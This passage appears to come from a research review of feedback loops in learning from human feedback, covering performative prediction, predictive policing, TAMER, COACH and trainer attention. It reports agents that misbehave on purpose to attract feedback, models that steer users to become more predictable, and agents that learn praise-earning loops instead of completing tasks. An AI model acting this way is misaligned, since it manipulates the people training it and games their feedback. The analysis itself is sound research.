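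Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a learner samples the apparently worse option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Suppose the passenger's true interest in every object is 0.5, and the first look reads 0.7 or 0.3 with equal probability. After a high reading, the car takes three more looks, which average 0.5, and its estimate becomes (0.7 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.55. After a low reading, it takes only one more look, and its estimate becomes (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4. The average of the two estimates is 0.475, which is too low even though no single look was biased. If the car took no further looks after a low reading, the average would fall to 0.425.

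More careful statistical reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Denrell also shows that in this setting, most Bayesian learners, which update their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate an option's value.

Denrell and March find that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias. Suppose the car starts with an estimate of 0.6 for fountains, stops visiting them if the estimate falls below 0.5, and happens to get a first reading of 0.3. With an update rate of 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.45 and the car stops visiting. With a rate of 0.2, it falls only to 0.54, so the car visits fountains again. However, the slower car also takes longer to drop objects that really are dull.

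### Selection with accurate records

The two-speed car goes wrong because its own behaviour inflates some readings. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows that selective data collection alone can mislead a system, even when every record is accurate.

An urn of red and black balls can model one police officer who covers two areas, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, so the records contain no false entries. Their only flaw is that they leave out crime in the area the officer doesn't visit that day.

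If both areas have the same crime rate, an officer who chose between them by tossing a fair coin would soon discover this. In the urn, however, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the long-run share still varies around one half with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The crime rate affects only how fast the urn fills. Two identical cities could therefore end up with very different patrols, and years of genuine records would appear to justify both.

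If the rates differ even slightly, the long-run result is no longer random. With a crime rate of 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the officer eventually spends all the time in B, because visits produce records that lead to more visits, and visits to B produce records slightly more often. Ensign and colleagues consider the right allocation to be proportional to crime, which would send the officer to A on about 48% of days.

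But the runaway can take a very long time when the two rates are close. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and ignoring chance, B's count grows as A's count to the power of 1.1. Area A would need about 3.5 billion recorded crimes before B had nine times as many. With rates of 10% and 20%, B would reach that lead when A had nine recorded crimes. For nearly equal options, early luck matters more than the runaway over any realistic period.

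When incident rates differ more between areas, the loop can send all police to the area with the higher rate within a few years. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of policing in two areas of Oakland, using an urn model that gradually discarded old records. The areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. The model eventually sent all police to the first area, although a split proportional to incidents would have sent 56.7% of them there.

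Information that arrives regardless of the agent's choices limits the damage. In the policing model, it comes from residents who report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Applying the formula of Ensign and colleagues to different rates and weights gives these long-run shares for area A:

| Crime rates in A and B | Weight on residents' reports | Proportional share for A | Long-run share for A |
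|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | none | 48% | 0% |
| 10% and 11% | 10% | 48% | 38% |
| 10% and 11% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 10% and 20% | 50% | 33% | 27% |

Giving even a small weight to independent reports prevents a complete runaway, although some bias remains. In the car's case, an independent report would be a passenger saying they like fountains when they haven't just seen one.

The formula treats residents' reports as more reliable than they are, since it assumes that they reflect the true crime rate and that police presence doesn't affect them. Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that real reporting is noisy and uneven. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial policing system, and found that it seemed to remain susceptible to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents. Filtering the records to account for where police had been sent brought its predictions close to the correct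 shares.

### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general condition for a loop to settle. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the thing it predicts. In their framework, people's responses to a model shape the data, so each model produces its own data distribution. Retraining means choosing the model with the lowest prediction error (loss) on the data the previous model produced.

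They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The earth mover's distance measures this shift as the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. γ describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so weak influence on people (small ε) and a sharply curved loss (large γ) favour convergence.

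In the car's linear loop, this reduces to a condition on the loop gain *G*. If the loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the reading, β and γ both equal 1. If the random error in the readings also doesn't depend on the estimate, raising the estimate by one unit shifts all the readings by *G*, so ε = |*G*|. The condition is then |*G*| < 1, or *G* < 1 when the gain is positive. Retraining from scratch on the latest data corresponds to an update rate of 1.

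Perdomo and colleagues also prove convergence for gradual updates, but under a stricter condition. For the car's loss, that condition requires a gain below one half, and lower still for larger steps, although the linear loop settles at any positive gain below 1. The theorem also has to cover less convenient cases, so a system that fails its condition will not necessarily run away.

A cut-off violates the condition because a tiny change in the estimate can cause a jump in the data. The two-speed car had two self-confirming labels for the same object. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no self-confirming prediction, where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A two-speed car would do something similar if slowing down lowered the reading, for instance by annoying the passenger.

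### What a stable model has achieved

A *stable* model is the best fit to the data that it produces itself. Retraining on that data returns the same model, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. An *optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data produced after people respond to that candidate.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. With the same numbers, the coin could stand for a passenger who would look at 70% of statues and 30% of murals without the car's influence. The car predicts the chance that the passenger will look and adjusts its driving accordingly, which moves the actual chance by one-fifth of the difference between the prediction and 50%.

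| Model | Predicted chance of looking at a statue | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the passenger's interest but still has the lower error, because its extreme predictions make the passenger's behaviour more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in contrast to *learning*, which fits people as they currently behave. An objective that includes people's later responses can therefore reward an agent for making its user more predictable.

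Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the model has little influence on people, provided the loss is sharply curved and doesn't change too fast with the data. With stronger influence, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss, counting the model's effect on the data.

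In the linear loop, the stable and optimal estimates are both *t*/(1 − *G*), because at that value the estimate matches the average reading and only random error remains. If the passenger's true interest were 0.3 and the gain were 0.5, an estimate of 0.6 would meet both standards, because neither compares the estimate with the true interest.

### What later theory relaxes

Later work applies the theory to more kinds of systems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits neural networks better. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. In the car's loop, averaging over past rounds acts like a small update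 rate, which reduces overshooting but doesn't help when the gain is positive and above 1.

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) drops the assumption that people respond only to the current model. Their responses may also depend on earlier models, and different groups may adapt at different speeds. Redeploying the same model can then produce different data, as it would with a passenger still getting used to the car.

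Better algorithms can do only so much when the influence is strong. Retraining requires the ratio εβ/γ to be below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once the ratio rises slightly above 1, even approximating a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of mutually best strategies in a game. No efficient method is known for finding one. This result holds even for squared error and linear responses, but it concerns models with many parameters. In the car's one-number loop, the fixed point is easy to calculate, although the estimate moves away from it when the gain is above 1.

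*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the difficulty by picking a model at random from those the system has trained. The mixture becomes stable if the training method has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so it covers cut-offs and responses that depend on past models. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, retraining on all past data makes the estimates approach one half.

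That guarantee wouldn't help the passenger who prefers the fountain. The car's estimates of 0.55 for the mural and 0.45 for the fountain are already stable, because each estimate matches the readings it produces.

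## How does a learner's behaviour change how much feedback people give, and about what?

In the models of the car, every drive produced a reading for each object the car passed, but a person who trains an agent by pressing buttons can choose not to respond. That choice depends partly on what the agent does. Experiments with game-playing agents show that the information an agent displays can greatly increase the number of responses, but that more feedback doesn't reliably produce a better agent.

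### TAMER: learning from approval

Much of the evidence comes from TAMER, a training method that Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for example with two keys. The agent trains a model, Ĥ(*s*, *a*), to predict how much immediate approval the person would give for action *a* in situation *s*. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. Most reinforcement learning adds up expected rewards over many future steps, but TAMER doesn't, because it assumes that the trainer weighs an action's later consequences before giving feedback.

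After a response *h*, the agent corrects its prediction in proportion to the error, *h* − Ĥ(*s*, *a*). Suppose a Tetris agent predicts +1 for laying a piece flat and +0.4 for standing it upright. Assume for simplicity that the two predictions are independent and that each update removes a fifth of the error. If the trainer responds to the flat placement with −1, the prediction for that placement falls to 0.6. A second −1 lowers it to 0.28, and the agent tries the upright placement instead.

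This agent therefore explores in response to the trainer's disapproval. If the trainer doesn't respond, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, and the agent will make the same choice the next time the situation occurs. Knox and Stone found that disapproval led to enough exploration in their tasks, but they note that an agent needs another way to explore if the trainer doesn't know about some actions or can't judge them.

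### Does misbehaviour attract more feedback?

If learning depends on the trainer's attention, an agent might benefit from behaviour that attracts it. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, tested whether a TAMER agent could get more feedback by playing badly whenever its trainer went quiet. Students trained agents to play Tetris in one of three groups:

- **Greedy (19 people):** the agent always chose the placement with the highest predicted approval.
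- **Reactive (30 people):** the less feedback the trainer had recently given, the more likely the agent was to choose a placement it rated lower.
- **Yoked (30 people):** the agent misbehaved in the same way, but in response to the feedback record of a matched trainer in the reactive group. Its mistakes therefore had no connection with its own trainer's attention.

The reactive agents responded quickly because the latest placement made up about 80% of the feedback score. After a run of steady feedback, one placement without feedback cut the score from 1 to 0.2.

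In the full sample, feedback frequency did not differ significantly between the groups, and the greedy agents learned better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). The researchers had expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and train the best agents. All the agents used their highest-rated placements in the final tests, so the greedy agents' advantage reflects what they had learned rather than deliberate mistakes during testing.

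Knox and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that trainers gave more feedback when the agent responded to their silence by making deliberate mistakes. They base this claim on a second analysis, limited to trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines per game. They reasoned that a deliberate mistake stands out only when the agent otherwise plays well. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave feedback more often than the greedy group, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

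This analysis kept 16 greedy trainers but 10 in each of the other groups, partly because excluding a trainer also meant excluding that trainer's match. It also selected people by how well they trained the agent, which the agent's misbehaviour may have affected. Those who trained a misbehaving agent well may have been unusually attentive to begin with.

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for why the misbehaving agents didn't learn better. One is a selection effect, in which feedback on bad placements helps the agent tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, while a good player needs to choose between the best few. The agent's simple model may even have become less accurate about good moves as it adjusted to bad ones. The other explanation is that misbehaviour frustrated the trainers and made their feedback less accurate.

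To separate the effect of the agents' placements from that of the trainers' responses, the researchers suggest keeping each agent's placements but replacing the trainers' responses with those of a fixed scoring rule. If the agents from the misbehaving groups still learned less, their choice of placements would be the cause. The researchers don't report having run this test.

### Showing trainers a number to improve

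An agent can also attract attention without playing worse. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (not the OLIVE team) added a bar graph above the Tetris board. Some trainers saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, others saw its uncertainty about each placement, and a control group saw no graph. Participants trained their agents online as often as they liked over seven days, and the analysis covered 51 participants.

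An earlier report on the same experiment, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, gives the increases as percentages:

| Graph | Trainers | Extra training time | Extra button presses | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

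Both graphs significantly increased the number of button presses. Trainers who saw the uncertainty graph gave by far the most feedback, but their agents performed worst, averaging about 30% below the control group. Agents in the performance group did about 34% better than the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and p = 0.27), though the abstracts of both papers present the performance group's improvement as a finding. The experiment gives good evidence that the graphs changed the trainers' behaviour, but only weak evidence that they changed how well the agents played.

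Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a saying from management research, "you get what you measure", meaning that people who see a number tend to work on it and neglect other goals. Uncertainty was easy to lower because the graph calculated it as the weighted distance between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. Any feedback, right or wrong, could therefore lower the uncertainty of similar boards later on. The performance graph also drew attention to a number, but the trainer could raise it only by training a better player.

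The records of play fit this explanation. After about 300 placements, trainers who saw the uncertainty graph began giving feedback on a wider range of boards than other trainers did, including many with pieces piled up in the middle. Those who kept to a narrower range trained better agents.

Li and colleagues also simulated distracted trainers by taking the control group's recordings and adding random approval or disapproval to some of the placements that had received no response. When they did this for 25% of those placements, the resulting agents had about the same final performance and average uncertainty as the uncertainty group's agents. Random presses could therefore account for the result, though the simulation doesn't show that people actually pressed at random. After the first 400 placements, adding responses to 50% fitted the uncertainty levels better than adding them to 25%.

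Such presses are especially harmful in TAMER because a random press goes into the training data with the same weight as a considered one. A trainer with no opinion about a placement can stay silent without affecting the model, but the graph may have led some trainers to press at random instead, which would add noise to the data.

The uncertainty graph may also have affected some people more than others. Among trainers who saw it, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They might have tried harder to relieve an agent that looked unsure. But this was one of 24 correlations in the analysis, and only 38 participants filled in the questionnaire, so the result is tentative and needs another study to confirm it.

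### Trainers who adapt to the learner

People form an idea of how an agent learns and change their feedback to suit it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. The participants could send Sophie a reward between −1 and +1 at any time, either for the situation as a whole or for a particular object.

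The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to lose interest and give less feedback. In interviews, participants said they gave more once they realised their feedback was helping, even when Sophie didn't react at once. Visible progress seems to have encouraged them. The increase came late for the algorithm, since this kind of reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

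Sophie's responses also affected what the feedback was about. Many participants used the object rewards to point out what Sophie should pick up next, although the instructions described them as feedback on what it had done. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, which could only have been a suggestion. The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened, so some of these suggestions must have reinforced unrelated actions. Many people stopped giving object rewards after noticing that they made no difference. Their later rewards alone would therefore give the false impression that they no longer wanted to guide Sophie.

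A similar process might explain why about 70% of all rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on negative rewards because Sophie appeared to ignore them.

In later experiments, Thomaz and Breazeal gave participants a separate way to suggest actions. According to CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses research papers, this meant Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task. They then made Sophie look at objects before acting, with longer looks when it was less certain. Li and colleagues report that people gave less redundant guidance, but that Sophie didn't learn any better.

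That is still useful, because people put in less effort for the same learning. The uncertainty graph had nearly the opposite effect. This may be because Sophie's gaze pointed to a particular object when advice could help, whereas the graph gave trainers a score they could improve with any button press. But the two studies used different tasks and kinds of feedback, so they don't test this explanation directly.

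### When the trainer stops watching

As an agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so its trainer has less reason to watch. Researchers who study pilots and other operators call inadequate monitoring of a usually reliable system *automation complacency*. In closed-loop training, complacency also makes the data harder to interpret, because a lack of feedback can mean either that the trainer is satisfied or that they have stopped watching.

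Suppose the passenger's car passes one cyclist in ten too closely. When the passenger is watching, they object to 90% of those passes and never object to a safe one. The same driving then produces very different records:

| Share of passes the passenger watches | Passes that lead to an objection | Chance that a pass without an objection was too close |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
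| 10% | 0.9% | 9.2% |

If the car treats silence as approval, it will appear to have become ten times safer when the only change is that the passenger is looking less often. This measurement effect can hide a real decline in safety. If the car began passing one cyclist in five too closely, a passenger who watched a tenth of the passes would object to only 1.8% of all passes, compared with the attentive passenger's 9%. A feedback loop forms if the lack of objections makes the passenger more confident in the car and so less likely to look up.

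Knox and Stone's TAMER doesn't treat a trainer's silence as feedback. It skips the update because the trainer may be distracted, or may be satisfied with the result and have stopped training. OLIVE likewise adds nothing when a player doesn't shoot. But ignoring silence doesn't supply the objections that people didn't make, so the agent will go on making an error that nobody has seen.

The training experiments give only indirect evidence of complacency because they counted button presses, not how long people watched. Knox and colleagues suspected that teachers would sharply reduce their feedback once an agent seemed good enough. They compared 27 people who knew they were teaching a Tetris agent with 30 who believed they were critiquing a recording, and so had no reason to stop when the agent had learned enough. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and produced similar agents. This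 is evidence against the idea that people cut back because they know they are teaching, but both groups may have paid less attention over time.

Trainers in the study by Li and colleagues could leave whenever they wanted. By 2,800 placements, everyone in the control group had stopped, and the agents' performance had levelled off well before then. The records can't show whether these people were satisfied, bored or discouraged. Sophie's trainers, who gave more feedback over time, had a single task to finish and were paid $5 to $10 depending on how well Sophie did. Someone who lives with a robot for a year may not keep giving feedback as they did.

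In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) designed a robot that adapts to whether a person is watching, rather than trying to keep them watching. While a person watches, the robot chooses actions the person hasn't yet seen half the time, and actions with more approvals than disapprovals the other half. When the person leaves, it chooses only approved actions if any are available. A robot that puts away cups would therefore try new methods only when somebody could stop it from breaking a cup.

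In simulation, the robot had to push a cup to the edge of a table without knocking it off. A program acted as the teacher, approving of moves towards the goal and disapproving of moves away from it. When the program gave feedback in 20 of 100 practice rounds, the robot earned 44% more total reward than a version that did not account for the teacher's attention. The advantage fell to 26% when the program attended half the time and 6% when it always attended.

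The researchers then tried the method with a real robot arm and analysed the results of ten participants. Over the first 20 rounds, the two versions performed about equally well (p = 0.79). When they continued each robot's training in simulation without further feedback, the attention-dependent version did somewhat better, but not significantly (p = 0.085).

Participants followed a schedule in which they watched ten rounds, sat behind a curtain for five, returned for four and left again for the last one. The robot didn't have to detect whether anyone was paying attention, and its performance didn't affect when people left. The experiment therefore tests how a robot can cope with inattention, but not whether a competent robot causes it.

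The method also has its own weakness, since one mistaken approval puts an action on the approved list unless a disapproval offsets it, and the robot may then repeat that action for as long as it is alone. The robot doesn't count silence as approval, so it won't become more confident in the meantime, but nobody will correct it either.

### Agents that choose when to ask

An agent that asks for help doesn't need a person to watch it constantly. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat human attention as a limited budget. Under their method, SPARQ, the agent asks for help when its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. It must then wait before asking again.

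They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube:

| When the agent asks | Final success rate | Share of question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |

SPARQ and random asking both matched constant questioning with half as many requests. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the task being so simple that help is about equally useful at any moment. They expect SPARQ to do better than random asking on harder tasks, and note that it spreads its questions more evenly, which could tire people less.

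The "human" was actually an oracle, a program that supplied a corrective action whenever the agent asked. Each question carried the same small fixed penalty, and the oracle's thousandth answer was as good as its first. A real person might answer carelessly after many interruptions, or watch less closely between questions, assuming the robot will ask if something is wrong. The teacher in the simulated cup task was also a program. It missed a tenth of the moves even when attentive, but good performance by the robot never made it less attentive.

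SPARQ also relies on a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the person, such as the distance between the arm and the cube. The passenger's car has no such measure. In the two-speed example, the wrong labels for the mural and the fountain agree with the car's readings, so nothing appears to have stalled or got worse. A rule like SPARQ's wouldn't prompt the car to ask which of the two the passenger prefers.

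## Why does the same action earn praise at one time and blame at another?

People often judge an action against what they have come to expect from the agent. Such *policy-dependent feedback* is a form of the judgement effect. It can help an agent learn if the training method accounts for it. But if the method treats each piece of feedback as a fixed score for the action, the agent can unlearn the behaviour that the person is praising.

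### The virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, whose labels included scolding, a mild electric shock, praise and treats.

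Everyone watched three walks. The first two differed between the groups, but the third was always "alright". The researchers compared the responses to the first step of that third walk:

| First two walks | Third walk | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

All three groups judged the same step, and the dog followed a script whatever feedback it got, so the difference in their judgments must come from what they had learned about the dog beforehand. Tiredness could explain the earlier finding that trainers give less feedback over time, but it can't easily explain why one group praised a step that the others punished.

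Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the other two, so the experiment is good evidence that people reward improvement but doesn't show that they punish decline more than a lack of progress. The researchers also told participants in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, and this label may have contributed to the effect. The result concerns a single step by a dog that never learned, so it can't show how people's standards change over months with an agent that learns.

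### Better or worse than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the *advantage function*, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows its policy. V(*s*) is the total it can expect if it also uses its policy to choose the first action. V(*s*) is therefore the average of the Q values in situation *s*, weighted by how often the agent takes each action there.

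Suppose a hard stop by the passenger's car has a value of 0, a moderate stop 5 and a smooth stop 10. If the car has a habit, it makes its habitual stop 98% of the time and each of the other two 1% of the time.

| How the car usually stops | V | Advantage of a hard stop | Advantage of a moderate stop | Advantage of a smooth stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.15 | −0.15 | +4.85 | +9.85 |
| All three equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
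| Smoothly | 9.85 | −9.85 | −4.85 | +0.15 |

Feedback for the moderate stop goes from about +5 to about −5, although the stop's value is 5 throughout. Praise for smooth stops fades almost to nothing as they become normal. Animal trainers learn to do both on purpose. They reward a rough attempt at first, punish it once the animal can do better, and taper praise for behaviour it has mastered.

The advantages in every row average zero when weighted by how often the car makes each stop. If passengers gave exactly this kind of feedback, a terrible car and an excellent one would have the same average rating, so engineers couldn't use it to tell whether the car was improving.

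People's feedback only partly matches the advantage function. A dog that takes the same route every time has zero advantage because it does no better or worse than usual. Yet people who saw three walks that were just alright gave the last one a clearly negative score. They probably also had the better route in mind. This is fortunate, because if people gave pure advantage feedback, a car that always passed cyclists too closely would never get a complaint.

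### How COACH learns from relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training method around this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It doesn't learn to predict approval. It uses each response to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the learning rate and *f* is the person's feedback. π(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent takes the action, and ∇π(*s*, *a*) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise raises the action's probability, blame lowers it and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π stops the agent from favouring actions merely because it takes them often. An action it takes 10% of the time gets a tenth as many updates as one it always takes, but each update is ten times as large.

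Feedback is hard to match to the right action because people respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are reacting to. The researchers' TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken between 6 and 24 further actions by the time a response arrived. COACH assigns feedback to the action six steps earlier. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a running total of recent update directions in which older actions count for less.

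For ordinary praise and blame, the trace shrank by 5% per step, so an action from a second earlier had about a fifth of its original weight. For a special reward of +4, the trace shrank by only 0.01% per step, so an action from a minute earlier kept 83% of its weight. This let the trainer reinforce a whole sequence at once. One of the researchers used this system to teach the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each.

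The word "convergent" in the name refers to a theorem about this type of update. The policy approaches a local optimum, where no small change would improve it, if the average feedback equals Q(*s*, *a*) minus any number that is the same for every action in that situation. The advantage, Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*), meets this condition because V(*s*) doesn't depend on the action.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies a gap in this guarantee. COACH ignores the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In the paper's example, an agent can collect 10 at once or collect 4 and then 10. If each step of delay halves a reward, the first option is better, by 10 to 9. An agent that ignores the discount compares 10 with 14 and picks the second. COACH can therefore settle on a poor policy when trainers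 score only an action's immediate reward or mark actions as right or wrong. Shah and colleagues expect COACH to converge with advantage feedback, and they prove that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback. Neither version is reliable if the trainer's feedback doesn't follow one of these patterns.

### Can people tell how an agent usually behaves?

To give exact advantage feedback, a trainer would have to know the agent's policy exactly. In practice, people estimate the policy from the actions they see, and they can be wrong. For example, a passenger who wrongly believes that the car usually stops smoothly would give a moderate stop −4.85 instead of the correct +4.85.

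This does less harm than it seems to. The same passenger would give a hard stop −9.85, so over many stops the car would still learn that moderate stops are better than hard ones. The theorem still holds if a trainer is too strict or too lenient, as long as they are equally strict or lenient about every action in a given situation. But if the passenger has only an approval button and a disapproval button, they will press disapproval for both stops, and the data won't include the difference between them.

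In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer from watching an agent learn by showing 43 people videos from the beginning, middle and end of training. One agent learned to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and another learned to push medication to a target. The researchers sorted 832 statements into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. They suggest that observers may have credited the agents with more deliberate strategy than they had, and that people's assumptions about a task can distort what they infer. Participants gave the agents no feedback, so the study doesn't show whether such misreadings change praise or blame. But a trainer who mistakes a random move for a plan could easily misjudge what the agent usually does.

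Designers can make an agent's behaviour easier to read, but trainers then see less of how strongly it favours each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes Deep COACH, a neural-network version of COACH tested in the video game Minecraft. The theory requires the agent to choose actions at random according to their probabilities, but the researchers found the resulting mixture too hard for trainers to interpret. Deep COACH therefore always takes its most probable action, so an action with a probability of 51% looks just as habitual as one with 99%.

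Some inconsistent feedback has nothing to do with expectations. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students to help a simulated car build up enough momentum to climb a hill. Ten judged the car's last action, and ten recommended its next one. The recommendations were about twice as accurate as the judgements, and 66% of the judgements were positive.

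Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused much of the gap. A late judgement is applied to the next action, which an untrained agent picks more or less at random, while a late recommendation is usually still correct. They could also have counted policy-dependent praise as a mistake, because they compared each judgement with the best possible action and made no allowance for improvement. Delay probably does not explain the virtual dog results, because participants judged each step before seeing the next one.

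### How praise can cause unlearning

TAMER, which trains a model to predict approval, treats each response as an example of a fixed score for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues built a case where this fails. They wanted the TurtleBot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first gave it many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once, it began to move forward.

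In a made-up example, rapid rewards have added up to a predicted score of 4 for staying, and the predicted score for moving forward is 3. A single reward of 1 for staying is then 3 points lower than expected. If an update removes half of that error, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, and moving forward becomes the preferred action. The trainer only eased off, as people do when a learner gets something right, but TAMER treats the smaller reward as a drop in the action's quality. Under COACH, by contrast, any positive response makes staying more likely.

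This was a demonstration on one robot, designed to expose the problem, so it doesn't show how often unlearning happens in ordinary training. The researchers also ran a simulation in which a program supplied the feedback. When the program gave exact advantage feedback, COACH did best, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved in 100 attempts at the task. When it gave a fixed score for each correct action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The update rule printed for the simulated TAMER adds up the feedback instead of correcting a prediction, so its failures may not have the same cause as the robot's.

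A different problem arises when an agent tries to maximize human praise over time, as standard reinforcement learning does. It may learn a *positive reward cycle*, a loop of behaviour that keeps earning praise without completing the task. For example, if a passenger praises the car whenever it returns to its lane, the car can earn more praise by repeatedly leaving the lane and returning.

The simulation gave +1 for a correct step, +5 for reaching the goal and nothing for a harmless step backwards. The best route took nine steps and earned at most 14. Stepping forwards and backwards forever was worth about 50, even with later rewards discounted by 1% per step. Q-learning, a standard method that maximises total reward, therefore avoided finishing and performed badly. Advantage feedback removes this incentive, since a step backwards earns blame and repeating a habitual step forwards earns almost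 nothing.

### Replaying old feedback

Policy-dependent feedback goes out of date when the policy changes, which is a problem for engineers who want to reuse it. If a passenger praised a moderate stop when the car usually stopped hard, replaying that praise once the car usually stops smoothly will teach it to stop less smoothly.

Deep COACH stores stretches of behaviour that ended in feedback and replays them, multiplying each update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the car had a 50% chance of making a moderate stop when the passenger praised one, and has a 5% chance now, the old praise gets a tenth of its original weight.

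This standard correction accounts for the change in how often the agent takes an action, but not for the change in what the person would say about it. The weight is never negative, so it can amplify outdated praise but can't turn it into blame. If the agent had a 1% chance of making a moderate stop when the passenger praised one and has a 50% chance now, the weight multiplies that praise by 50, although the passenger has probably stopped praising moderate stops.

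In the worked example, we can convert the old feedback into what the passenger would say today. Adding the old V of 0.15 to the old advantage of 4.85 gives 5, the value of a moderate stop, and subtracting the current V of 9.85 gives −4.85. However, this requires a record of how the car used to behave and an estimate of what the passenger had come to expect, and it assumes that the passenger still wants the same thing.

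### Criteria that change during grading

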